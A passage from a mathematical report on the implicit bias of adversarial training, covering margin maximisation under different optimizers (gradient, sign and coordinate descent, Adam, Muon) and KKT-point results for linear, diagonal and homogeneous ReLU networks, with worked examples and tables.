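| Adversarial | $p=2$, radius tuned to $T$ | small constant | $\mathrm{poly}(n)/\sqrt T$ | $\mathrm{poly}(n)/\sqrt T$ |
| Adversarial | $p=\infty$ | any constant | $\log\log T/\log T$ | $\log\log T/\log T$ |
| Adversarial | $1<p\le2$ | over loss | $\log n/T$ | $\sqrt{\log n/T}$ |
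| Adversarial | $1<p\le2$ | over loss, momentum | $\log n/T^2$ | $\sqrt{\log n}/T$ |
| Adversarial | $2<p<\infty$ | over loss, momentum | $\log n/T$ | $\sqrt{\log n/T}$ |

For $p\le2$, adversarial training matches clean training in its dependence on $T$ and $n$ under both adaptive schedules. It had seemed inherently slower because constant-step results for adversarial training were compared with adaptive-step results for clean training. For finite $p$ above 2, the best proven rate is slower by a factor of $T$, but these are upper bounds, and the gap may come from the proof. A proof that adversarial training can be slower exists only for $\ell_\infty$ attacks with constant steps. The rates in the table are measured in steps rather than computation. Finding the worst perturbation takes almost no computation for a linear classifier, but in a network every PGD step adds a gradient computation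 to each update.

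## How the optimizer's norm and the parameterisation change the limit

The $\ell_2$ norm in the limit comes from gradient descent, so a different update rule gives a different norm. Changing the parameterisation of the same linear classifier can also change the norm.

### Steepest descent in a general norm

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, and the answer depends on how one measures length. For a gradient $g$ and the $\ell_r$ norm, the step is

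$$\Delta w=\arg\min_v\ \langle g,v\rangle+\tfrac12\|v\|_r^2 .$$

Three cases have familiar names:

- Gradient descent ($r=2$) steps by $-g$.
- Coordinate descent ($r=1$) changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry.
- Sign descent ($r=\infty$) changes every weight by the same amount, $\|g\|_1$, against the sign of its gradient entry.

For $g=(-3,1)$, the steps are $(3,-1)$, $(3,0)$ and $(4,-4)$.

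*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) analyses steepest descent in any norm on separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps. From any starting point, the ratio of the lowest score to that norm of $w$ converges to its maximum. The limit is therefore a classifier with the smallest value of that norm among those with $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1$ for every $i$. This does not hold for the squared loss, where the limit can depend on the step size.

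A small $\ell_r$ norm means a large margin in the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* points out that clean training with coordinate descent therefore already finds the linear classifier most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and clean training with sign descent finds the one most robust to $\ell_1$ attacks. Papers on Adam and sign descent usually name a margin after the norm of the weights, so their "$\ell_\infty$ margin" is the $\ell_1$ margin in this report.

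### The adversarial version

Tsilivis and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for adversarial training. They study steepest flow, the limit of steepest descent as the steps become infinitely small. Under $\ell_p$ attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, steepest flow in the $\ell_r$ norm approaches the solution of

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ \text{ for every } i,$$

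which is the smallest-$\ell_r$-norm classifier that scores at least 1 on every perturbed point. The case $r=2$ is the result of Li and colleagues.

Let $\gamma_{r,p}(\varepsilon)$ be the highest worst-case score that a weight vector of $\ell_r$ norm 1 can guarantee on all examples. The proof follows the one for gradient descent, with distances measured in the $\ell_r$ norm and gradients in its dual. It uses the inequality $\|g\|_{r^*}\ge\gamma_{r,p}(\varepsilon)\,L$, which holds for every subgradient $g$ of the adversarial loss $L$. It also requires the loss to tend to zero. Tsilivis and colleagues infer this from the loss being decreasing and bounded below, but that shows only that the loss converges. The inequality proves that the limit is zero, since it gives $dL/dt\le-\gamma_{r,p}(\varepsilon)^2L^2$ and hence $L\le1/(\gamma_{r,p}(\varepsilon)^2\,t)$. This argument requires $\varepsilon<\gamma_p$.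 The printed theorem also allows $\varepsilon=\gamma_p$, where the loss cannot tend to zero.

The theorem determines only the limit of the margin. The direction also converges if a single direction attains the maximum margin, which is always true for $1<r<\infty$. For coordinate and sign descent, several directions can attain the maximum.

### A mixture of two norms

As with gradient descent, the limit has the same direction as a solution that refers only to clean points:

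$$\min_w\ \|w\|_r+\kappa\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues state this for some positive coefficient. The earlier calculation for gradient descent carries over and gives its value:

$$\kappa=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_{r,p}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The attack's share again grows with the radius, because $\varepsilon$ rises while the robust margin falls to zero.

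If $r=p^*$, the two norms are the same, so training attains the largest $\ell_p$ margin at every feasible radius, including zero. Gradient descent under $\ell_2$ attacks is the familiar case. Likewise, coordinate descent under $\ell_\infty$ attacks attains $\gamma_\infty$ at every feasible radius, whereas gradient descent would require knowing $\gamma_\infty$ in advance.

This example compares all three optimizers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the earlier two-point dataset, $(\frac12,\frac14)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12)$ with label $+1$. Each entry gives the limit direction and its $\ell_\infty$ margin.

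| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), 0.500 | (2, 1), 0.417 | (1, 1), 0.375 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0), 0.500 | (8, 3), 0.432 | (1, 1), 0.375 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0), 0.500 | (6, 1), 0.464 | (1, 1), 0.375 |
| 0.3 | (1, 0), 0.500 | (1, 0), 0.500 | (1, 0), 0.500 |

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the limit of gradient descent turns gradually, but the limit of sign descent stays at $(1,1)$ until $\varepsilon=0.25$ and then jumps to $(1,0)$. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, the attack cancels the second coordinate of the first point.

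### Do all optimizers agree at the largest radius?

Tsilivis and colleagues claim that the choice of $r$ no longer matters at the largest feasible radius, $\varepsilon=\gamma_p$, because every algorithm produces the same solution. Their lemma shows that any classifier that separates the perturbation balls at this radius has the maximum robust margin for every $r$, but only because that maximum is zero. If several classifiers separate the balls, the lemma doesn't determine which one training reaches, and the flow theorem doesn't apply at this radius.

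Letting $\varepsilon$ approach $\gamma_p$ from below is more informative. The $\ell_p$ margin of each limit lies between $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma_p$, so if a single direction attains $\gamma_p$, the limits for all $r$ approach that direction and the claim holds. A single direction always attains $\gamma_p$ for attack norms with $1<p<\infty$. Under $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, several directions can tie for the largest margin. The $\ell_r$ norm then determines which of the tied directions the limits approach, as the $\ell_2$ norm does for gradient descent.

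Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent and sign flow can converge to different directions at every radius below the maximum margin $\gamma_\infty$. One example is the dataset with points $(1,1,1)$ and $(2,1,-1)$, both labelled $+1$, for which $\gamma_\infty=1$. At every radius below 1, gradient descent converges to the direction $(6,5,3)$ and sign flow converges to $(2,2,1)$. Both directions attain the maximum margin, as does every nonnegative weight vector whose first entry is at least twice its third. The radius has no effect because each optimizer's solution to the clean problem already has the smallest possible $\ell_1$ norm, so adding a multiple of that norm to the objective does not change the solution's direction.

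Such ties are rare when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. In Tsilivis and colleagues' simulations on random data, gradient descent and coordinate descent performed alike once the radius was large enough.

### The same classifier with different weights

A diagonal linear network computes the score $\langle u_+^2-u_-^2,\,x\rangle$, where the squares apply to each entry separately. Any weight vector $w$ can be written as $u_+^2-u_-^2$, so the network represents exactly the linear classifiers, but gradient descent adjusts $u_+$ and $u_-$ instead of $w$.

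The theorem for homogeneous networks, the subject of the next section, says that adversarial training by gradient flow favours a small $\ell_2$ norm of the trainable weights. To see what this means for $w$, consider one coordinate and write $w_j=a^2-b^2$ with $a=u_{+,j}$ and $b=u_{-,j}$. This is the product of $s=a+b$ and $t=a-b$. The sum of squares to be kept small is

$$a^2+b^2=\tfrac12(s^2+t^2)\ \ge\ |st|=|w_j|.$$

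For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when $|s|=|t|$, which means $a$ or $b$ is zero. The smallest penalty for representing $w$ is therefore $\sum_j|w_j|$, and minimising the $\ell_2$ norm of the trainable weights is equivalent to minimising $\|w\|_1$ under the robust constraints. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the result is a classifier with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, as with coordinate descent.

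Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the loss reaches zero, and they prove convergence only to a KKT point. Some KKT points are not minima, because when $a$ and $b$ are both zero for some weight, the gradient with respect to both is zero whatever the data. On the two-point dataset at $\varepsilon=0.1$, $w=(0,6.67)$ is such a point, with an $\ell_1$ norm of 6.67, while the minimum is 2.5, at $w=(2.5,0)$. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that techniques from work on clean training can rule out such limits, but they do not prove this.

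Suppose all entries of $u_+$ and $u_-$ start at the same positive value. The gradient with respect to $u_{+,j}$ is $2u_{+,j}$ times the gradient with respect to $w_j$, so each entry of $u_+$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size. For this dataset at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the perturbed points are $(0.4,0.15)$ and $(0.4,0.4)$, and the first always has at least as much weight in the gradient as the second. The logarithm of $u_{+,1}$ therefore rises at least 1.45 times as fast as that of $u_{+,2}$, so the direction of $w$ tends to $(1,0)$ instead of $(8,3)$.

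### Adam, Muon and sign updates

The steepest-flow theorem covers adversarial training with sign descent, at least in continuous time. No theorem appears to identify the limit of adversarial training with Adam or with Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, and Feng and Paudice list none in their related work. The existing results for these two optimizers are for training on clean data.

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares, separately for each weight. A small stability constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises how this constant decides the outcome for linear classifiers:

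- With a fixed positive constant, Adam converges to the largest $\ell_2$ margin. The gradient shrinks to zero, so the constant eventually dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent.
- Without the constant, all weights move by similar amounts, as in sign descent, and the limit has the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm of the weights.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider Adam without its stability constant more realistic, because the constant is typically negligible throughout a real run. But the limit of this version can depend on batch size. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, construct datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the solution with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, not the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin. Sign descent with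 momentum has the same limit for any batch size.

AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that this sum stays finite, so the early steps permanently affect the scaling, and the limit can depend on the starting point and the step size.

Gronich and Vardi extend the results for clean training to smooth homogeneous networks. Adam without its stability constant leads to a KKT point of the margin problem for the $\ell_\infty$ norm of all the weights. For Muon, the norm is the largest singular value of any weight matrix. Both results assume that the learning rate decays and that the weights converge in direction.

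Some of the linear results should carry over to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Once the signs of the weights stop changing, adversarial training is clean training on fixed, shifted points, as in the two-point example for gradient descent. On that dataset at $\varepsilon=0.1$, positive weights also stay positive under Adam, so the clean results imply the limit $(8,3)$ with Adam's stability constant and $(1,1)$ without it. The argument fails when the limit contains zeros, because those weights can keep changing sign. For a single weight vector, Muon's update is the momentum vector rescaled to length 1, so Muon should converge to the same limit as gradient descent.

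Experiments with adversarially trained networks show large differences between optimizers. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Muon, and AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, on CIFAR10 image classifiers trained for 100 epochs with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at each run's best checkpoint.

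| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (convolutional) | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WRN-34-10 (wider convolutional) | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |

*Generalist++* (2025) trains separate base learners for clean and adversarial data. Adam worked well for the clean learner, but replacing SGD with Adam for an adversarial learner noticeably lowered robust accuracy.

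The poor results for Adam are consistent with the linear theory, in which favouring weights with a small $\ell_\infty$ norm is the wrong bias for resisting $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But implicit bias concerns which solution an optimizer reaches among those that fit the training data, and the transformer trained with AdamW classified only 17.9% of clean test images correctly, which looks like failed optimisation. The runs also used weight decay, an explicit penalty that keeps the weights finite.

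Yan and colleagues' own explanation is that Muon limits how fast each layer's spectral norm can grow. Their theorem bounds that norm by about $1/\lambda$ for weight decay $\lambda$. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the bound is about 2,000 per layer, which is far too large to certify any robustness.

The ranking of optimizers from linear models also does not transfer directly to networks. In small experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues on handwritten digits, sign descent gave higher robust accuracy than gradient descent in fully connected networks but lower in convolutional ones.

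## Deep linear and homogeneous networks

Theorems describe the limit of adversarial training less precisely for deep networks than for linear classifiers. Those for deep networks cover homogeneous networks, whose output $\Phi(\theta;x)$ satisfies $\Phi(\alpha\theta;x)=\alpha^L\Phi(\theta;x)$ for every $\alpha>0$. Fully connected and convolutional networks with the ReLU activation, $(z)_+=\max(z,0)$, and no bias terms (constants added inside a layer) have this property, with order $L$ equal to the number of layers. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive constant does not change the predicted labels, so they again depend only on the direction of $\theta$.

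### The margin of a homogeneous network

The basic result concerns clean data. Write $q_i(\theta)=y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ for the score of example $i$, positive when the network is right, and $q_{\min}$ for the lowest score. Doubling the weights multiplies every score by $2^L$, so Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, compare networks by the normalised margin

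$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{q_{\min}(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

The matching constrained problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i(\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

When a network is scaled so that its lowest score is 1, the objective equals $\frac12\bar\gamma^{-2/L}$. Among networks scaled this way, the one with the smallest weights therefore has the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li prove that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, every limit point of $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ has the same direction as a KKT point of this problem.

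These results require three conditions besides homogeneity. The scores must be locally Lipschitz in the weights and obey a chain rule, which holds for almost every network in use. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do. Finally, the summed exponential loss $\mathcal L=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$ must be below 1 at some time $t_0$. Any misclassified example would contribute at least 1, so from then on the network classifies every training example correctly.

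The theorem is stated for limit points because the direction might never converge. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever, but Ji and Telgarsky later ruled this out for networks built from the usual operations.

The normalised margin can fall for short periods, for instance when a step improves several examples at the expense of the lowest-scoring one. Lyu and Li therefore track a smoothed margin, which replaces the lowest score by a quantity computed from the loss:

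$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|_2^L},\qquad \bar\gamma-\frac{\log n}{\|\theta\|_2^L}\ \le\ \tilde\gamma\ \le\ \bar\gamma .$$

With two examples whose scores are 3 and 3.2, $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ is 2.40, while the smallest score is 3. The gap is never more than $\log n$, so it becomes negligible relative to the scores as the weights grow.

The smoothed margin never falls after $t_0$, and the reason is short. Homogeneity gives Euler's identity, $\langle\nabla q_i,\theta\rangle=Lq_i$. With $\rho=\|\theta\|_2$ and a dot for the time derivative, it follows that

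$$\rho\dot\rho=\sum_i e^{-q_i}\langle\nabla q_i,\theta\rangle=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\ \ge\ L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L).$$

Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. This is the squared outward speed, $\dot\rho^2$, plus the squared sideways speed, $\rho^2\|\dot{\hat\theta}\|_2^2$, where $\hat\theta=\theta/\rho$ is the direction. Substituting both facts into the derivative of $\log\tilde\gamma$, the outward part cancels and leaves

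$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\ \ge\ L\,\frac{\|\dot{\hat\theta}\|_2^2}{\dot\rho/\rho}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Outward growth never lowers the smoothed margin, and any change of direction raises it.

Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin grew as they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell, which also speeds up margin growth in linear classifiers, brought the loss below $10^{-800}$ and the margin to about 0.0012. The networks' $\ell_2$ robustness also improved noticeably on training and test images. Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent with finite step sizes requires a network that is twice differentiable in its weights, which excludes ReLU, so the experiments support margin growth in networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

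However, long clean training cannot replace adversarial training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identify settings in which every KKT point of the clean problem for a two-layer ReLU network is vulnerable to small $\ell_2$ perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the data exist.

### Deep linear networks and ℓ2 attacks

*Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lv and Zhu, 2022) extends both the linear and the homogeneous theory to adversarial training. (Bochen Lv, also spelled Lyu, is not the Lyu of the clean-training theorem.) The first result concerns deep linear networks, $\Phi(x)=W_L\cdots W_1x=\langle w,x\rangle$, which train several weight matrices but represent only linear classifiers. On linearly separable data, the direction of the product $w$ converges to the maximum-margin direction of the unperturbed dataset. This result requires $\ell_2$ attacks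 with radius below $\gamma_2$.

Gradient flow shows the mechanism most clearly. The adversarial loss depends on the layers only through $w$, and for any such loss the flow leaves the matrix

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$$

unchanged for every pair of neighbouring layers. The last layer is a single row, so $W_L^\top W_L$ has rank one. The layer below it must then have nearly rank one too, once the weights are large. Suppose the conserved matrix has spectral norm 0.1 and the last layer has grown to length 3. The largest singular value of $W_{L-1}$ is then within 0.02 of 3, and all its others are at most 0.32. Repeating the argument down the network, each layer approaches a rank-one matrix whose output direction matches the input direction of the next, and the lengths of the layers keep pace with one another.

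For aligned layers, the product moves according to

$$\dot w=-\|w\|_2^{2-2/L}\big(g+(L-1)\langle g,\hat w\rangle\hat w\big),\qquad g=\nabla L_\varepsilon(w),\quad \hat w=\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In a linear network with $L$ layers, the part of the gradient along the overall weight vector $w$ is multiplied by $L$, while the part perpendicular to $w$ has the same form as in a one-layer classifier. As with one layer, an $\ell_2$ attack doesn't turn $w` by itself. The clean support vectors turn it, towards the same direction as in clean training. Ji and Telgarsky proved the result for clean training in 2019, and the attack and the depth change only the speed of convergence.

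Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the limit is in general a different direction, again as with one layer.

### Rescaling the weights leaves the attack unchanged

For nonlinear networks, the perturbation $\delta_i$ of example $i$ depends on the weights $\theta$ in a complicated way, but only through their direction, so $\delta_i(\alpha\theta)=\delta_i(\theta)$ for every $\alpha>0$. The theory of homogeneous networks therefore still applies.

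A small network makes this easy to check. Give the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ the label $+1$, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ the label $-1$. No linear classifier separates them, but this two-layer ReLU network with four hidden units does:

$$\Phi(x)=(x_1+x_2)_++(-x_1-x_2)_+-(x_1-x_2)_+-(x_2-x_1)_+ .$$

When both coordinates are positive, the formula reduces to $2\min(x_1,x_2)$. Doubling every weight in both layers multiplies the output by 4. The table shows attacks of radius 0.5 on the point $(1,1)$. They use the usual software convention that the derivative of ReLU at zero is zero.

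| Attack | Perturbed point | Score | Score with doubled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact $\ell_\infty$ | any point with smaller coordinate 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| FGSM | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 4 |
| Exact $\ell_2$ | (0.5, 1) or (1, 0.5) | 1 | 4 |
| Normalised gradient, $\ell_2$ | (0.646, 0.646) | 1.29 | 5.17 |

The perturbed points are the same before and after doubling, for a reason that differs slightly from attack to attack:

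- The exact attacker minimises $y\Phi$ over a ball. Multiplying a function by a positive constant doesn't move its minimisers, even when several tie.
- FGSM uses only the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Rescaling the weights multiplies that gradient by a positive number, which changes no sign.
- The normalised-gradient attack, also called the fast gradient method or FGM, divides the gradient by its length, so the positive number cancels.
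- PGD adds only a projection, which doesn't involve the weights, so if two runs start from the same point, all their later points agree. A random start has to be the same for both.

An attack whose steps are proportional to the raw loss gradient would fail the test. At $(1,1)$ that gradient has length $\sqrt2\,e^{-2}\approx0.19$, and doubling the weights shrinks it to $4\sqrt2\,e^{-8}\approx0.002$. With a fixed number of steps, the perturbations would shrink toward zero as the network grew more confident, and adversarial training would revert to clean training.

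### From fixed perturbations to KKT conditions

Write $\tilde q_i(\theta)=y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i+\delta_i(\theta))$ for the attacked score of example $i$. The constrained problem for adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde q_i(\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Lv and Zhu's theorem covers homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations from FGSM, FGM or PGD. The normalised weights approach the direction of a KKT point of a margin-maximisation problem. Its constraints apply to the adversarial examples, which change with the direction of the weights. The data need not be linearly separable, but at some point in training the network must correctly classify the adversarial versions of all training examples.

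The proof can follow the clean one with $\tilde q_i$ in place of $q_i$.

1. *The attacked scores are homogeneous.* The perturbation stays the same when $\theta$ is multiplied by $\alpha$, so the input to the network is the same too, and $\tilde q_i(\alpha\theta)=\alpha^L\tilde q_i(\theta)$. Euler's identity then holds for the attacked scores.

2. *The smoothed adversarial margin never falls.* This margin is $\log(1/\tilde{\mathcal L})/\|\theta\|_2^L$, where $\tilde{\mathcal L}=\sum_i e^{-\tilde q_i}$ is the adversarial loss. The earlier calculation applies from the moment $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ drops below 1, provided that the flow lowers $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ at a rate equal to its squared speed.

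3. *The weights diverge.* Let $\tilde\gamma_0$ be the smoothed margin at that moment. Since the margin stays at least as large, $\|\theta\|_2^L\le\log(1/\tilde{\mathcal L})/\tilde\gamma_0$. Combining this with the bound on outward speed gives
$$-\frac{d\tilde{\mathcal L}}{dt}\ \ge\ L^2\,\tilde\gamma_0^{2/L}\,\tilde{\mathcal L}^2\,\big(\log(1/\tilde{\mathcal L})\big)^{2-2/L}.$$
The right side is positive as long as the loss is, so the loss goes to zero. No finite weights attain zero loss, so the weights go to infinity. In the clean case Lyu and Li prove exact rates, a loss of order $1/\big(t(\log t)^{2-2/L}\big)$ and a weight length of order $(\log t)^{1/L}$. One layer gives back the linear rates. In a three-layer network the weights grow only like the cube root of $\log t$, although the scores still grow like $\log t$.

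4. *At many moments the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.* The smoothed margin is bounded above, so its total increase is finite, and the inequality for its growth limits how much the direction can turn while $\log\rho$ goes to infinity. There must be later and later moments at which $\|d\hat\theta/d\log\rho\|_2$ is as small as one likes. This quantity is the tangent of the angle between the weights and their velocity, $\sum_ie^{-\tilde q_i}\nabla\tilde q_i$. When the angle is small, $\theta$ is almost a positive combination of the gradients of the attacked scores. As in the linear case, the examples with the lowest attacked scores dominate the combination.

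5. *The conditions hold exactly in the limit.* Near-KKT points could in principle converge to something else if their multipliers grew without bound. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition prevents this by requiring a direction that raises every active constraint at once. Here $\theta$ itself is such a direction, because $\langle\nabla\tilde q_i,\theta\rangle=L\tilde q_i>0$. Lyu and Li also show that one can approach any limit point through near-KKT moments, so the conclusion covers all of them.

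The choice of attack matters for the proviso in step 2, because the weight update ignores how the perturbation changes with the weights. By step 1, the perturbation stays the same when the weights grow outward, but it changes when they move sideways. With the exact worst-case attack, the update is still the true gradient wherever the worst perturbation is unique, by Danskin's theorem. The attacked score is a minimum of locally Lipschitz functions, so it is also locally Lipschitz, and for ReLU networks under $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks it obeys the chain rule. The adversarial theorem then follows directly from the clean one, because the clean proof uses the scores only as functions of $\theta$.

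Approximate attacks lack this protection. In the four-unit network, a small change in the input weights of the third unit, from $(1,-1)$ to $(1.01,-1)$, makes the unit respond slightly to the point $(1,1)$. The normalised-gradient attack of radius 0.5 then moves that point almost straight down instead of along the diagonal. The attacked score drops from 1.29 to 0.99, and the smoothed margin falls with it. The same can happen in training whenever the boundary of a ReLU unit crosses a training point. A theorem for FGSM, FGM or PGD must therefore assume that the attacked scores change continuously, which holds for instance if the network is linear across each perturbation ball. That assumption is plausible for small radii but doubtful at the radii that practitioners use.

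The constraints are also only as strong as the attack used in training. If training uses FGSM, the theorem concerns the margin on FGSM examples. That margin may not hold on PGD examples, as the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues showed.

### The margin in weights and the distance in inputs

The adversarial margin in the theorem is a score divided by a power of the weight length. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "robustness margin" for a different quantity, the size of the smallest change to a training input that changes its predicted label. The two are closely related for a linear classifier, but in a nonlinear network the normalised margin gives only a lower bound on the size of that change.

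For a fully connected ReLU network, the bound comes from how fast the score can change. Moving the input by one unit of $\ell_2$ norm changes the score by at most the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, $\prod_l\|W_l\|_F$, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Under the exact $\ell_2$ attack, every point in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_i$ has a score of at least $\tilde q_{\min}$. The distance from each training point to the decision boundary is therefore at least

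$$\varepsilon+\frac{\tilde q_{\min}(\theta)}{\prod_l\|W_l\|_F}.$$

The formula has the same form as the one for the $\ell_p$ margin of a linear classifier, but with an inequality instead of an equality. Training can enlarge the second term, but the product of norms usually overstates how steep the network is, so the true distance can be large even when this term is small.

Lyu and Li also consider this layer-by-layer normalisation for clean training. Networks without bias terms are homogeneous in each layer separately, so Lyu and Li define a margin that divides by the product of the layer norms instead of $\|\theta\|_2^L$. A smoothed version of this margin also never decreases once the loss is small enough. Rescaling a single layer does not change the perturbations of the scale-invariant attacks, so this result also holds for adversarial training under the exact attack.

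### KKT points of deep linear networks

For a fully connected deep linear network, every KKT point has the largest margin, which settles the limit for attacks other than $\ell_2$. Let $A=W_L\cdots W_2$ be the row vector that the upper layers compute. The KKT condition for the first layer is

$$W_1=A^\top\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon v)\Big)^\top,$$

where $z_i=y_ix_i$, $v$ is the unit attack direction, and $\lambda_i\ge0$ is positive only for examples with attacked score exactly 1. Multiplying by $A$ from the left gives

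$$w=\|A\|_2^2\sum_i\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon v).$$

With $\alpha_i=\|A\|_2^2\lambda_i$, these are the optimality conditions of the convex problem for a single weight vector, whose only solution has the robust max-margin direction $u_\varepsilon$. For the two points $(\frac12,\frac14)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1, a deep linear network in the KKT limit therefore has direction $(8,3)$, the same as a one-layer classifier. Without the attack, the max-margin direction is $(2,1)$.

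This agreement comes from the fully connected structure. Among layer weights that produce a given $w$, the smallest sum of squared layer norms is $L\|w\|_2^{2/L}$. This increases with $\|w\|_2$, so a small norm of the trainable weights means a small $\ell_2$ norm of $w$. In the diagonal networks of the previous section, it meant a small $\ell_1$ norm instead.

### Other optimizers, bias terms and low-rank weights

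As in the linear theory, other optimizers lead to different norms. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) prove this for clean training with steepest flow. Once a homogeneous network reaches perfect training accuracy, a margin that depends on the algorithm's norm starts to increase, and every limit point corresponds to a KKT point of the margin problem for that norm. This result should combine with the exact-attack argument in the same way, since both use the scores only as homogeneous functions of the weights.

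Networks with bias terms are harder to analyse because scaling all the weights no longer scales the output by a single power. In a three-layer network with a constant added in the second layer, for example, doubling all weights doubles the constant but quadruples the signal it is added to. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin increase in networks with bias terms too, but left the proof open. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) gives a proof for clean data, covering networks whose scores differ from those of a homogeneous network by a lower-order amount. It shows that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the homogeneous part. In adversarial training, the perturbations of such a network would change less and less as the weights grow and the constants lose influence, but a proof would still have to control that change.

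In *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) study networks for inputs with several channels, such as video from several cameras. The layers of these networks use three-way arrays of weights instead of matrices. The researchers deduce from the adversarial theorem that, under certain conditions, highly over-parameterised ReLU networks of this kind tend towards weights of approximately low rank, after a linear transform across the channels, when trained adversarially by gradient flow. The attacker may use any norm, including the nuclear norm, which sums the singular values of an input arranged as a matrix. This resembles the collapse to rank one in deep linear networks, but the rank need not fall to one because ReLU units can need several directions to fit the data. The analysis includes standard fully connected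 ReLU networks as the special case with one channel, where the layers are ordinary weight matrices.

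## What the deep-network theorem does not guarantee

For a linear classifier, only the robust max-margin direction satisfies the KKT conditions. Lv and Zhu's theorem for homogeneous networks leads to the same kind of conditions, but many of a network's possible weight vectors can satisfy them, and some are poor solutions.

### KKT points that are not maxima

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, studied when the KKT point that clean training reaches has the largest normalised margin. Their smallest counterexample is a diagonal network with four weights and the score $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$. The only training example is $(1,2)$ with label $+1$, and training starts from $a=b=(1,0)$. The gradient with respect to $a_2$ is proportional to $b_2$, and the other way round, so both stay at zero forever. The weights grow in the direction $a=b=(1,0)$,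 which gives a score of 1 with a squared norm of 2. For any $s$ between 0 and 1, consider instead

$$a=b=\big(\sqrt{1-s},\ \sqrt{s/2}\big),\qquad \text{score}=(1-s)+2\cdot\tfrac s2=1,\qquad \|\theta\|_2^2=2-s.$$

However small $s$ is, the score is the same and the norm is smaller, so the limit is not even a local optimum. The best solution, at $s=1$, uses only the second coordinate and withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size up to 2, while the solution that training reaches withstands only those up to 1.

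Adversarial training from the same start doesn't help. At attack radii below 1, it reaches the same direction, because the second pair of weights stays at zero whatever the input. At radii between 1 and 2, the first pair also shrinks to zero and training never fits the data, even though a classifier using only the second coordinate would withstand the attack.

Weights rarely start at exactly zero, but a small positive start can be almost as bad. From $a=b=(1,0.1)$, the logarithm of the second pair grows twice as fast as that of the first, but the second coordinate does not contribute half of the score until the score reaches 100. The loss is then about $10^{-43}$, which no real run reaches. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5 shortens the delay in this case. It shifts the example to $(0.5,1.5)$, so the logarithm of the second pair grows three times as fast as that of the first, and the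 two coordinates contribute equally at a loss of about 0.003.

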